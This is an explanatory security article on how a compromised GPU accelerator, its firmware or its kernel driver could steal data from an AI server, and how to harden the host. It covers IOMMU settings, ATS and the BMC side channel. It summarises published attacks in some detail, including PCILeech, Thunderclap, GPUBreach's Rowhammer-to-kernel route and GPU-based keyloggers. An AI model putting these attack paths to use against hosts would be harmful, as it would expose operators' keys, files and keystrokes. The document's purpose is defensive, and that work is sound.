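# Data theft through a compromised AI accelerator or its driver, and how to defend the host

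## The parts of an AI server and what a spying component would need

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the arithmetic for AI models. It sits inside a server, reads and writes parts of the server's memory, and depends on a driver, which is software that runs with the operating system's highest privileges. This access raises the question of whether the accelerator or its driver could spy on the server. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoor that would give anyone remote access or control (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

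Whether a component could steal data depends largely on which parts of the server hold data, which parts can reach them, and which parts have a cable to the outside.

### One server, part by part

The server that contains the accelerators is called the host. It has its own CPUs, memory, disks and operating system. Nvidia's DGX B300, an eight-GPU machine, is a typical example. Nvidia lists two Intel Xeon CPUs, 2 TB of host memory (expandable to 4 TB), eight 3.84 TB solid-state drives for cached data, and two smaller drives for booting. The CPUs run the operating system and all ordinary programs. Host memory holds the data those programs are using, such as open files, a password someone has just typed, encryption keys, and data on its way to the accelerators. The drives hold the rest of the machine's data. The B300's cache drives encrypt their contents, which protects the data if someone steals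 a drive. This gives no protection on a running machine, because the drives decrypt files whenever the operating system reads them.

Each GPU has its own 288 GB of memory, which holds models and the data they are processing. The server's GPUs have about 2.3 TB in total, more than the host has as delivered. The GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and with the rest of the server over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a computer's main board and its add-in devices.

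An accelerator uses direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe to read and write host memory without the CPU handling each transfer. Network cards and disks routinely do the same, and an accelerator that had to wait for the CPU to copy every batch of data would be idle much of the time. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the hardware that limits DMA. It translates the addresses that devices request and, if the operating system has configured it strictly, lets each device reach only the memory regions the operating system has mapped for it.

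An accelerator also contains small processors that do no AI arithmetic. The software that runs on them is called firmware. On Nvidia's chips, the GPU System Processor (GSP) takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to carry out on the host's CPU, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in Nvidia's driver manual. The firmware files come with the driver, and GPUs from the Turing generation onwards use them by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's description of the driver as split between the host CPU and the GSP. Some former driver code therefore runs inside the accelerator, where security software on the host can't see it, and a new driver package can also bring new code for the chip.

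The other part of the driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel code can read any program's memory, open any file and use any network connection. The permission checks that restrict ordinary programs are also kernel code. AI programs load data and start computations by calling user-level libraries, which sit above the driver. Nvidia's CUDA is the best known. A library runs with the permissions of the user who started the program, so a malicious one could take that user's files but would need another flaw to take everyone's.

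A malicious driver can access everything on the host from the start, while a malicious chip can access only its own memory and whatever it can reach over PCIe. The IOMMU may restrict what the chip can reach.

Most operators also run a management agent, a program that collects telemetry, which is data a system reports about itself, such as temperature, load, errors and identity. With Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, Nvidia says the customer installs a small agent on the host that streams GPU telemetry off the premises to a cloud service Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the agent only reads data and doesn't change the host's configuration. Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can check what the agent collects. It calls the service optional and says its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

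The same agent handles attestation, in which a device provides a cryptographically signed statement of what it is and what firmware it runs. The agent requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them using its on-device certificates. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that nobody has swapped the firmware, but it cannot show that the firmware Nvidia shipped is harmless.

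The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that allows remote administration even when the server isn't working. For example, the B300 will not boot with fewer than three of its twelve power supplies running, but its BMC stays available. The BMC has its own 1 Gb/s network port and gives an administrator a remote keyboard, screen, mouse and storage.

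The BMC also has a path to the accelerators that bypasses the host's operating system. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) specifies this path in a draft for the Open Compute Project, an organisation through which companies share data-centre hardware designs. Management messages travel over a slow side connection, separate from the PCIe link that carries the work. The BMC uses this connection to read temperature and power, authenticate the accelerator, request measurements of its firmware and install new firmware. It typically finishes discovering the accelerators before the host operating system has booted. The draft also lists debug logs and support dumps as future traffic on this path. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* documents that firmware updates to the B300's GPU tray go through the BMC (Redfish is a standard web interface for managing servers).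 A defender who watches only the operating system therefore misses this channel to the accelerator, and an intruder who takes over the BMC gets both the channel and a remote keyboard on the host.

The B300 also has eight ConnectX-8 network cards, each running at up to 800 Gb/s, for the cluster network that joins servers working on the same model. Two BlueField-3 units, which are network cards with their own processors, connect it to the storage and management networks. Traffic that leaves a host or site is called egress, and on this machine it has to use one of a few ports.

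| Connection | What it joins | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | CPUs and host memory with accelerators, disks and network cards | Commands and DMA transfers |
| NVLink | Accelerators with one another | Model data |
| Side connection | BMC with accelerators | Telemetry, attestation, firmware |
| Network-card ports | Host and accelerators with other servers and storage | Cluster, storage and management traffic |
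| On-board Ethernet port | Host operating system with the management network | Administration |
| BMC port | BMC with remote administrators | Remote control, server management |

### The accelerator has no line of its own

An accelerator card normally has no network cable or internet connection. In Nvidia's port table for the B300, for example, every external port belongs to a network card, a BlueField unit, the main board or the BMC, and none belongs to a GPU. To send data out, the card can pass it to host software with a connection, such as the driver, an agent or another program. It might also pass data to a network card across PCIe, or to the BMC over the side connection. Otherwise, the data leaves the building only if someone carries the hardware out.

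Newer designs shorten one of these paths. In the B300, the ConnectX-8 network cards have moved into the GPU tray and connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe. Other manufacturers do the same; Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes an eight-GPU server with eight integrated ConnectX-8 cards. This is faster because data can pass between accelerator memory and the network without going through the CPU and host memory. But a firewall running on the host can't inspect traffic that bypasses them, so the network card or the switch at the other end of the cable has to filter it.

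The change is fairly small, because a ConnectX-8 is still a separate device with its own firmware and its own port, and that port leads to a cluster network that need not be connected to the internet. But a defender should treat an accelerator with network ports on the chip itself as a network card.

Blocker and colleagues expect a multi-GPU baseboard to have its own management controller, with a Redfish interface on a network connection. Whether that connection can be reached from outside the chassis depends on the server's maker, so the buyer should ask.

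### Backdoors and vulnerabilities

A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal authorisation, placed there on purpose. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that someone can exploit. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's public denial, discusses both unintended flaws and deliberate access. Spectre and Meltdown were CPU vulnerabilities, which industry and governments hurried to fix after researchers found them. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993, encrypted messages but gave the government a way in through a store of keys. Its makers built in this access deliberately but announced it openly, so it was not hidden. Researchers later found flaws in the chip that others could have abused.

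The post also distinguishes secret access built into hardware from optional software that the customer controls, such as diagnostics and monitoring. That seems right, since telemetry that an owner has knowingly switched on is neither a backdoor nor exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without its owner's permission. But the distinction holds only if the owner actually knows what the software sends, which is worth checking.

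A kernel flaw in a driver gives an intruder the same reach as a deliberate backdoor, so intent makes little difference to whoever defends the host. It matters a great deal when accusing a manufacturer, but it can be very hard to infer from code. In 2003, someone tried to slip a two-line change into the Linux kernel source. It looked like a routine check of a program's privileges, but it used one equals sign instead of two, so it granted full privileges instead of testing for them. Anyone could take it for a typing error. A flaw in an accelerator's driver therefore does not by itself prove that someone planted a backdoor, and a plausible innocent explanation does not rule one out.

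### Four things every spying component needs

Any compromised part, no matter who planted the code, needs four things to steal data: access to the data, somewhere to hold or process it, a way to send it out, and a trigger or instructions.

Access means being able to read the data in a usable form. The driver has access to the whole host. The accelerator has access to its own memory and to whatever host memory the IOMMU allows.

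A spying component also has to store and process the data it reads, which is easy to overlook. Host memory consists of fragments without file names, so the component has to find the interesting ones and keep them until it can send them out. Storage need not be a problem, since the B300's accelerators have more memory than the host, although a large model may fill most of the accelerators' memory. Sorting the fragments is harder because it requires code in the driver, firmware or circuitry, where somebody may find it.

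The route data takes out of the server limits how much can be stolen and how fast. At full line speed, sending all 2 TB of the B300's host memory would take 20 seconds through one 800 Gb/s port, or nearly four and a half hours through the BMC's 1 Gb/s port. Either transfer should be easy to notice. But a stolen encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and almost any connection can carry that.

A trigger determines when the component acts and what it looks for. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security described one such trigger in a general warning about foreign chips, smart devices and software. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), manufacturers "could remotely control the devices via specific signals", ordering them to collect specified data and send it back. A trigger can also work without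 a network. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a tiny circuit added to a chip could gather electric charge until it was full, then switch on and give an attacker control of the system. The component could also be programmed to start on a certain date.

A compromised chip or driver needs access to the data, a way to send it out, enough space and code to pick out what matters, and a trigger to activate it. The theft fails if any one of the four is missing, so the defender needs to remove only one, but that one has to be removed completely. Severely limiting the speed of an outbound connection, for example, stops an attacker from copying a whole disk, but a key is small enough to get out anyway.

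A host that is safe against data theft may still be open to harms that require less access. A remote off-switch would need a trigger but no data, and a chip would need hardly any access to report its location.

An ordinary management agent, on the other hand, has all four with its owner's consent: it reads the system, stores and processes what it reads, sends the result out over the host's network and acts on a schedule. A malicious update to such an agent would therefore need no new route and would produce traffic that the site already expects. This is not evidence against Nvidia's agent, whose code anyone can inspect.

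Defenders can also work through the four requirements in order, starting with what the component can reach, because a firm limit there may be enough on its own. Next comes what it could gather and keep, and then the routes by which data could leave, which the operator largely controls and can monitor. The trigger is the hardest to rule out because it could be anywhere in the driver, firmware or silicon, and checking those is slow and never gives complete certainty.

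## Establish what a compromised chip or driver can reach

An attacker could spy on a host through its accelerator by compromising the chip's silicon, its firmware, the kernel driver, or the installer and management agent that come with the driver. These four targets give very different access to the host, and some are much harder to clean than others.

| Where the compromise sits | What it can read | Who could plant it | Does reinstalling the host's software remove it? | What it still depends on |
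|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The accelerator's memory, and any host memory the IOMMU lets it reach | The chip's designer, a supplier of part of the design, or the factory | No, the owner has to replace the accelerator | Loose IOMMU settings or a driver flaw to reach the rest of the host, and another component to send data out |
| Firmware | The accelerator's memory, any host memory the IOMMU lets it reach, and the driver's management messages | The manufacturer, a thief with its signing keys, or an intruder who finds a firmware flaw | Partly: a clean driver package replaces the firmware files on the host's disk, but firmware stored on the card stays | A chip that accepts its signature, loose IOMMU settings or a driver flaw, and another component to send data out |
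| Kernel driver | Everything on the running host, and the accelerator's memory | The manufacturer, someone who tampers with the driver before it arrives, or an intruder with administrator rights | Yes, if the new copies are clean and nothing has spread to firmware | An operating system that agrees to load it, and a network connection |
| Installer or management agent | Installer: every file, because it runs with administrator rights. Agent: whatever its account allows | The manufacturer, or someone who tampers with a download or an update | Yes, if the new copies are clean and nothing has spread to firmware | Someone to run the installer, and a network connection |

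An installer with administrator rights can install a malicious driver, which can load malicious firmware if the chip accepts the firmware's signature. Because an intruder can move from one component to another in this way, the table lists the minimum access they get from each starting point.

Firmware is awkward to clean because it is stored in more than one place. The driver package includes the firmware files for the GSP, the management processor on Nvidia's chips, so a clean package provides clean files. But an accelerator card also keeps start-up firmware in permanent memory, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace that firmware.

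### How a device reads the host's memory

A compromised chip reaches the host through direct memory access (DMA), so a defender needs to know how an ordinary DMA transfer works. For example, a program might use one to move a batch of training data from host memory to a GPU.

1. The program calls a library such as CUDA, which passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver asks the operating system to open that region of memory to the GPU, and gets back an address that the GPU can use.
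3. The driver writes the address and the length of the data into a queue in host memory that the GPU can also read, and signals that there is work.
4. The GPU sends read requests for that address over PCIe, and the host's memory system returns the data.
5. The GPU reports that it has finished, and the operating system can close the region again.

The fourth step is the weak point because the GPU generates its own read and write requests, and PCIe itself doesn't restrict them to the addresses in the queue. If the IOMMU is off, a malicious device can read or overwrite memory at any address.

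The IOMMU sits between PCIe devices and host memory. For each device, the operating system can fill in a table that maps the addresses the device uses to real locations in memory. Each entry covers one block of memory, called a page and usually 4 KiB, and records whether the device may read or write it. The IOMMU looks up each request in the table and passes it on if it finds an entry with the right permission. Otherwise the device gets an error and no data.

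Each lookup can take several memory accesses, so the IOMMU keeps recent results in a small cache. Most of the slowdown from using an IOMMU happens because this cache is too small or has to be cleared.

When the IOMMU blocks a request, Linux logs the device and the address it tried to reach, as the examples in the kernel's IOMMU guide show. An accelerator that repeatedly causes these faults is worth investigating, although an ordinary driver bug can cause them too.

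### With the IOMMU off, a device can read everything

*PCILeech*, a public tool by the developer ufrisk, uses a PCIe device to read and write a computer's memory without a special driver on the target machine. With an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can reprogram), it can reach all of the memory. It can also insert code into the running kernel, which is worse than reading memory because a device that can write to kernel memory can gain all the access a driver has.

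PCILeech doesn't work if the operating system uses the IOMMU, and according to ufrisk, recent versions of Windows and Linux block this kind of DMA by default. It also relies on hardware that its user has chosen for the purpose. It shows what a PCIe device can do to an unprotected host. Accelerators are PCIe devices, but this is not evidence that any accelerator on sale does it.

### Why the IOMMU does not settle the matter

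For some years, people who built DMA attacks reported that the IOMMU stopped them, but their devices only probed memory and did not interact with the operating system or its drivers. For *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues built an FPGA device that behaved like a working Intel network card, so that the operating system would load the normal driver and give the device access to memory. They then added malicious functions to the device.

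They attached it to nine machines, mostly laptops and desktops but including one with a Xeon server processor. Only macOS switched the IOMMU on by default. On Linux and FreeBSD, the researchers had to switch it on themselves before testing it.

| Operating system tested | Use of the IOMMU at the time | What the fake network card could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | None | All memory |
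| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional secure container | Almost all memory outside the container |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default, with one table for all devices | Other devices' network traffic, including decrypted VPN traffic, and full control of the machine before version 10.12.4 |
| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3 | Off by default, with one table per device when on | Control over what code the kernel ran |
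| Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 | Off by default, with one table per device when on | Stray kernel data and decrypted VPN traffic, and all memory on machines that supported address translation by the device |

The IOMMU worked as designed in these tests, and the exposure came from memory that the operating system had opened on purpose. A driver and its device must share some memory to work together, and the IOMMU can only open whole pages. On Linux, a network buffer might fill 2 KiB, and the other half of the page could hold unrelated kernel data, which the card could read and sometimes change. On macOS and FreeBSD, the shared pages also contained the address of a function that the kernel would later run, so the card could substitute another address.

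More data leaked because the operating system keeps a page open to a device until the device reports that it has finished. The fake card didn't report, and the researchers saw the kernel reuse other parts of the still-open pages for new data.

Markettos and colleagues compare the memory that a driver shares with its device to the system-call interface, through which programs request services from the kernel. Developers have spent decades hardening system calls against hostile programs. But they wrote drivers at a time when nobody expected hostile devices, and thousands of drivers still use whatever their devices send without checking it. This seems to me the most important finding for defending an accelerator host, because the accelerator's driver is large and exchanges a lot of data with the device.

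The fake device was a network card, so the experiment doesn't measure what a malicious GPU would get. The researchers did record which host addresses a real graphics card, an AMD RX 460, used while it ran games and graphics benchmarks. It accessed small blocks scattered widely across memory, whereas the network card they recorded reused a fairly small region. Confining a GPU tightly therefore takes many more table entries. Larger pages would reduce that number but expose more neighbouring data.

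Vendors responded mostly by defending against devices that a stranger might plug in. Apple patched its specific flaw, Microsoft began using the IOMMU against devices on Thunderbolt (an external port that carries PCIe), and Intel did the same in Linux. Watson (2025) notes in *Thunderclap*, a Cambridge lecture on work he co-wrote, that operating systems now trust Thunderbolt devices less than internal ones. An accelerator in a server is an internal device, so the server's owner can't count on these fixes.

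Watson also describes an attack that started from the firmware of a product on sale. In 2017, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, took over the firmware of a Broadcom Wi-Fi chip in phones by sending it malformed radio messages. It then used DMA to attack the phone's main processor. Many Android phones didn't use their IOMMU. iPhones did, but the researchers still got through by exploiting a flaw in how the driver handled the shared queue. Researchers have also run malicious firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs. None of this involved a server accelerator, but an accelerator, like the Wi-Fi chip, has its own processor, firmware and DMA.

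### Which settings to check, and what they cost

The IOMMU has to be on in both the server's start-up firmware and the operating system. Markettos and colleagues found machines whose firmware left it off. They also list earlier attacks made during start-up, before the operating system had finished setting up the IOMMU, and report that the CIA used such a method.

An IOMMU that is turned on does not restrict a device's DMA in pass-through mode, because the operating system lets the DMA bypass translation. The Linux kernel mailing list's *iommu* patch documents the boot option that makes this mode the default for all devices. Intel (2024) recommends pass-through in its Linux tuning guide for the Ethernet 700 Series network cards because it removes the DMA overhead on the host's own traffic. A server tuned for speed may therefore have its IOMMU on but no protection from its devices. On Linux,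 the defender can check the boot log for the "default domain type", which should be "translated".

The next line in the log gives the invalidation policy, which is either strict or lazy. In strict mode, Linux clears an old entry from the IOMMU's cache as soon as it closes a page to the device. In lazy mode, it clears entries later, in batches, so a device can keep using a closed page for a short time. Lei, whose patch added the general option for choosing between the two modes on Arm machines, describes lazy mode as trading isolation for throughput. The Linux kernel's build settings make lazy mode the default for Intel and AMD IOMMUs, so most AI servers will be using it unless someone has changed the setting.

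A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a device look up address translations in advance, store them, and mark its requests as already translated. The IOMMU then lets those requests through without checking them. In the Thunderclap tests, Linux turned on ATS for any device that reported supporting it, so the fake card could access all of the host's memory by reporting support.

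In a server with two CPUs, ATS saves the device a trip to the IOMMU on the far side of the machine. But it is safe only if the device is trustworthy, which the defender of a suspect accelerator can't assume. The Linux boot option `pci=noats` turns it off. PCIe switches can also reject requests marked as already translated, through a feature called Access Control Services (ACS), but Markettos and colleagues found that this was off by default.

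ACS also matters because traffic between two PCIe devices may never pass through the IOMMU if a switch connects them directly. In servers like the B300, GPUs and their network cards are connected this way, so the IOMMU can protect the host's memory without controlling what a GPU sends to its network card.

Estimates of the cost vary enormously, because it depends on how often the IOMMU's cache misses:

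- *Small transfers.* In *User Space Network Drivers* (2019), the researchers measured a 62% loss of performance when a network driver handled small packets in 4 KiB pages. With 2 MiB pages, the loss disappeared.
- *Accelerator arithmetic.* *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) covers a small embedded accelerator rather than a server. Translation added up to 23% to the running time of matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI, and up to 81% for a program that used memory more heavily. With a larger shared cache switched on, the overhead fell below 2% for every program tested.
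- *Strict invalidation.* Markettos and colleagues cite a loss of throughput of as much as 80% in demanding cases.

AI jobs tend to move data in large blocks, so their slowdown should be near the low end of the range, but none of these measurements comes from a current AI server. Operators therefore have to test the settings on their real workload. Turning off pass-through mode and ATS are the changes to try first, since either feature, if set loosely, can completely remove the IOMMU's protection. Strict mode closes a much smaller gap and can slow the workload more.

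### Why a driver needs no DMA trick

These settings apply only to the chip. A malicious driver can ignore them because it runs as kernel code, which can already read any file and any program's memory. The CPU's memory protection keeps programs from reading one another's data, but the kernel sets up that protection and can give itself access to any page of memory. A malicious driver can also read keystrokes before they reach a program. Even the experimental keyloggers that ran on a GPU relied on kernel code to find the keyboard's memory.

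The driver also decides much of what the IOMMU allows. In the second step of a DMA transfer, the driver asks the operating system to open memory to the device. A malicious driver could ask for far more than the device needs, and the IOMMU would enforce the resulting table as written. The IOMMU therefore guards against a bad chip only if the driver is sound. Where one company supplies both the chip and the driver, as Nvidia does, the IOMMU offers little protection against that company.

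A layer beneath the operating system can still keep data from the driver. For example, Windows 10 Enterprise has an optional container that Microsoft designed to keep encryption keys from the main kernel. Virtual machines apply the same idea more widely.

Operating systems try to keep malicious drivers out by checking signatures. A manufacturer signs its driver with a private key, and the operating system checks that the signature is valid and comes from someone it accepts. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, and it later published stolen files that included two of the company's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them to stay compatible with old software. Within days, security researchers found malware and hacking tools signed with the certificates, including remote-access trojans, the password-stealing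 tool Mimikatz, and at least one Windows driver.

This attack abused the trust that operating systems place in a driver's signature. The criminals signed code in Nvidia's name, and any Windows machine might accept that signature, so a host with an Nvidia accelerator was no more exposed than one without. The attack didn't involve a backdoor in Nvidia's driver. Administrators could defend themselves with a policy that admits only approved driver versions, rather than every driver with a valid signature. Most AI servers run Linux, where this loophole didn't apply, but a stolen key that a Linux host accepts would have the same effect.

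Flaws in genuine drivers are much more common, and Nvidia lists its own in regular security bulletins. The July 2025 bulletin includes a flaw in the Linux installer (CVE-2025-23279) that could let an attacker gain higher privileges by interfering at the right moment. The October 2025 bulletin includes one in the Linux driver itself (CVE-2025-23280) that could cause the driver to keep using memory after releasing it. Nvidia lists code execution and higher privileges among the possible results. A flaw's inclusion in a bulletin is not evidence that anyone has used it.

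### GPUBreach: from the accelerator to the whole host

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, showed that an attacker could start on the accelerator and take over a host with its IOMMU on. The attack begins with an ordinary user who is allowed to run CUDA programs and has no special rights.

The attack relies on an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and reading certain rows very rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside them and flip bits there. Lin and colleagues used such errors to corrupt the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. Their program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory.

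On the accelerator alone, the researchers recovered a complete secret key from Nvidia's cuPQC encryption library in 44 of 1,000 attempts and extracted the weights of a language model. Altering a single instruction in a maths library also cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to 0.1%, while changing the running time by less than 7%.

Memory errors gave the attacker control of the GPU, but reaching the host also required driver bugs. The IOMMU confined the GPU to the memory that the driver had opened to it, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researchers as calling "the GPU driver's own buffers". However, the researchers counted dozens of places where the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. False values in the buffers made the driver overwrite parts of the kernel, which gave the attacker full administrator control.

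The attack has significant hardware limits. The researchers ran it in full on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker could learn the kernel's location in memory by other published methods, and that the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. Two cloud providers they looked at had ECC off by default on such GPUs. The large accelerators in AI servers use a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on it when the researchers wrote.

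The driver half of the attack is more portable. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and it also worked with simulated bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server GPU. The host keeps running normally afterwards, but the GPU needs a reset, which is the one visible sign.

Two other groups announced Rowhammer attacks on GPUs at about the same time. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer does not give control of the host, and that GeForge does so only if the IOMMU is off. An enabled IOMMU therefore still stops some attacks, including GeForge and PCILeech. With it on, an attacker must also find a flaw in the driver, and Lin and colleagues found many.

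GPUBreach exploits unintended flaws and is not evidence of a backdoor, but a malicious accelerator could exploit the same driver flaws. The GSP and other parts of the GPU normally write the values that the driver fails to check. Malicious firmware on the GSP could therefore write false values directly, without Rowhammer, and reach the kernel of a host with an affected driver by the same route. Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer harder but would not prevent this attack.

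Lin and colleagues propose separate fixes for the memory errors and the takeover of the host. They suggest addressing the memory errors by keeping the GPU's memory tables apart from users' data, adding cryptographic checks to the tables, and using memory with better protection against Rowhammer. ECC helps, but it reduces usable memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%, and similar attacks on CPU memory have bypassed it by flipping several bits at once. To prevent the takeover of the host, they propose that the driver copy everything it receives from the GPU into a private buffer and check it before use. This is the fix that would also work against malicious firmware.

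Nvidia learned of the attack on 11 November 2025 and said it might update its existing Rowhammer notice, which recommends enabling ECC. Operators should therefore ask Nvidia whether any driver later than 580.95.05 checks these values, and shouldn't assume ECC solves both problems.

### The driver reaches further, but the chip is harder to clean

A compromised kernel driver can access the whole host as soon as it loads, and it can expand what the accelerator can reach. Compromised silicon or firmware starts with much less access, and on a well-configured host it needs a flaw in the driver to get further. The driver is also easier to attack, because tampering with a download or exploiting a published flaw takes far fewer resources than altering a chip during manufacture.

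A malicious circuit in the chip is the hardest compromise to clean up, because software can't remove it. Malicious firmware on the card is the next hardest. Reinstalling the host from clean copies removes a malicious driver, but the compromise can survive if the driver has already changed firmware on the accelerator, the BMC or the main board.

The worst case combines the two. Malicious firmware on the card could survive a reinstallation of the operating system, then use a flaw in the new, genuine driver to get back into the kernel. Separate attacks have covered parts of this sequence: the Wi-Fi attacks started from firmware, and GPUBreach got from a GPU to the kernel. The full sequence remains a theoretical possibility on a server accelerator. An operator who suspects the driver therefore has reason to reload the accelerator's firmware along with the operating system. One who suspects the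 chip itself has to replace it or confine it and its driver together.

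## Work out what stealing files, keystrokes and screens would take

On an ordinary workstation, keystrokes pass through host memory, the picture on the monitor comes from the graphics card's own memory, and files are stored on a disk that normally takes its commands from the operating system. A compromised chip can therefore reach the screen most easily and files least easily, while a compromised driver can get all three. Most published attacks ran malicious software on a genuine GPU without compromising the chip or its driver.

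### Keystrokes pass through host memory

When someone presses a key on a USB keyboard, the key's code arrives by DMA in a small buffer in host memory, where the keyboard's driver reads it. The buffer belongs to the kernel, so a malicious accelerator driver can read it but ordinary programs can't. A malicious chip could read it only if the IOMMU allowed the access, and the chip would first have to find the eight-byte buffer in memory.

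Ladakis, Koromilas and colleagues (2013), in *You Can Type, but You Can’t Hide*, built a keylogger, which is a program that secretly records what someone types, and made a GPU do the recording. It had two parts:

- *On the CPU.* A piece of kernel code ran once, found the keyboard buffer and opened it to the GPU.
- *On the GPU.* A small program read the buffer again and again by DMA, turned the codes into characters and kept them in the GPU's memory.

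The CPU part needed kernel privileges for two reasons. Linux puts the buffer at a different address after every restart, so the code had to search memory that ordinary programs can't read. CUDA lets a GPU reach only memory that belongs to the program using it, so the code also had to edit the kernel's memory tables to make the buffer appear to belong to that program. The code then removed itself, and the GPU kept reading the buffer.

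An ordinary program on the CPU had to start each reading. The researchers set the interval at 90 milliseconds, because even a fast typist holds a key down for about 100. On a desktop with 4 GB of memory and GeForce graphics cards, they measured a load of about 0.1% on the CPU and 0.00005% on the GPU. The GPU figure looks too low, because they also report that each reading took 0.005 milliseconds, which is about 0.006% of the interval. Nobody would notice either load. The GPU could also search the recorded keystrokes for credit-card numbers within milliseconds.

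An attacker who can run kernel code can already log keys, so the GPU gave the attacker a hiding place rather than new access. Once the kernel code was gone, a tool that checked the kernel for altered code would have found nothing, and virus scanners of the time couldn't analyse GPU programs. The keylogger read eight bytes every 90 milliseconds, or about 90 bytes a second, while the best detection method for malicious DMA relied on bulk transfers. Ladakis and colleagues suggested that defenders profile the GPU's activity instead.

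A defender who looks for the CPU program that started the readings may not find it running. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes later research in which an attacker with administrator rights kept GPU code running after killing the program that launched it. An attacker who also knew the driver's internals could remove the code from the driver's records, and inspecting host memory alone would then miss it. The investigator also has to examine the GPU's own memory tables and registers.

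The 2013 experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It ran on a 32-bit version of Linux, where searching 1 GB of kernel memory took at most 3.2 seconds. Search time grows in proportion to memory, so searching the DGX B300's 2 TB at that speed would take nearly two hours, although a modern CPU would be faster. Most Linux distributions now refuse unsigned kernel modules if the machine uses Secure Boot, which checks signatures from startup. An IOMMU in translated mode would also have cut off the GPU's access once the operating system closed the page. These changes make it harder to get into the kernel, but an attacker already there can still open the buffer to the GPU.

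Nvidia's accelerators now have the GSP, which helps the attacker because malicious firmware there wouldn't need a program on the CPU to wake it every 90 milliseconds. Nobody has shown such firmware logging keys. Security Affairs' *GPU-based malware, the evolution of rootkits and keyloggers* reports that developers released Demon, a proof-of-concept keylogger for the 2013 design, but gave few details.

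A much simpler keylogger did reach customers. In 2017 Thorsten Schroeder of the Swiss security company Modzero found one in the audio driver package on some HP laptops. The package installed a program that ran at every login and recorded every key so that it could respond to the microphone-mute key, according to Anquanke's *CVE-2017-8360:惠普笔记本音频驱动内置键盘记录器后门分析* (2017), a Chinese translation of Modzero's advisory. The program wrote the keystrokes to a file on the laptop. Schneier, in *Keylogger Found in HP Laptop Audio Drivers*, saw no sign of malice. Because the keylogger was an ordinary program that used no DMA attack or graphics card code, a defender who studies only the kernel part of a driver package would overlook it.

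### A malicious chip that planted its own keylogger

The 2013 experiment used a genuine GPU. In *Network-on-Chip Firewall*, LeMay and Gunter (2018) tested what a malicious GPU could do without help from a driver. They focused on phones, where the GPU and the CPU share a chip and its memory. They programmed an FPGA to behave as a small computer running Linux 3.1 and added a circuit that stood in for a malicious GPU.

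The circuit checked the images it received for display. If the colour values at the start of an image contained a specific hidden pattern, it treated the data that followed as a command to write to any address in memory. Any app is allowed to display an image, so an attacker could trigger the circuit by getting someone to view a picture.

LeMay and Gunter used this to plant a keylogger of fewer than 400 bytes in the running kernel. Whenever a character arrived from the user's terminal, the keylogger sent it in a network packet to a fixed address. The malicious circuit needed no network connection of its own because the altered kernel sent the packets. The attacker had to know exactly which kernel the machine ran, where the kernel's functions were in memory, and which part of the kernel the machine never used. LeMay and Gunter thought an attacker could realistically know this about a machine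 running a standard Linux distribution.

The researchers stopped the attack by putting a small hardware filter between the circuit and the memory. A single rule let the circuit reach only the area that holds the displayed image, so the keylogger could no longer reach the kernel. The filter does the same job as an IOMMU with much less hardware, and it delayed only six memory requests during a whole Linux session of start-up, downloads and file compression. However, when the researchers searched a mathematical model of the filter for weaknesses, they found that a circuit that broke the rules for sending requests could get an unchecked address through.

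Linux now normally loads its kernel at a different address each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on fixed locations as LeMay and Gunter did. On a server, a properly configured IOMMU would block the write itself. But the rule that worked in 2018 was unusually tight because that circuit needed only an image. An AI accelerator also has to share buffers with its driver, and GPUBreach got into the kernel through such buffers.

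### The graphics card already holds the screen

A graphics card draws the picture for the monitor and keeps it in an area of its own memory called the framebuffer. Browsers and document viewers also use the card to draw pages, so parts of those pages are stored elsewhere in its memory. A malicious card could read all of this without crossing the IOMMU or involving the driver. The driver could read it too, since it manages that memory. Sending out screen images would be harder than sending out keystrokes, because one uncompressed full-HD image takes about 8 MB.

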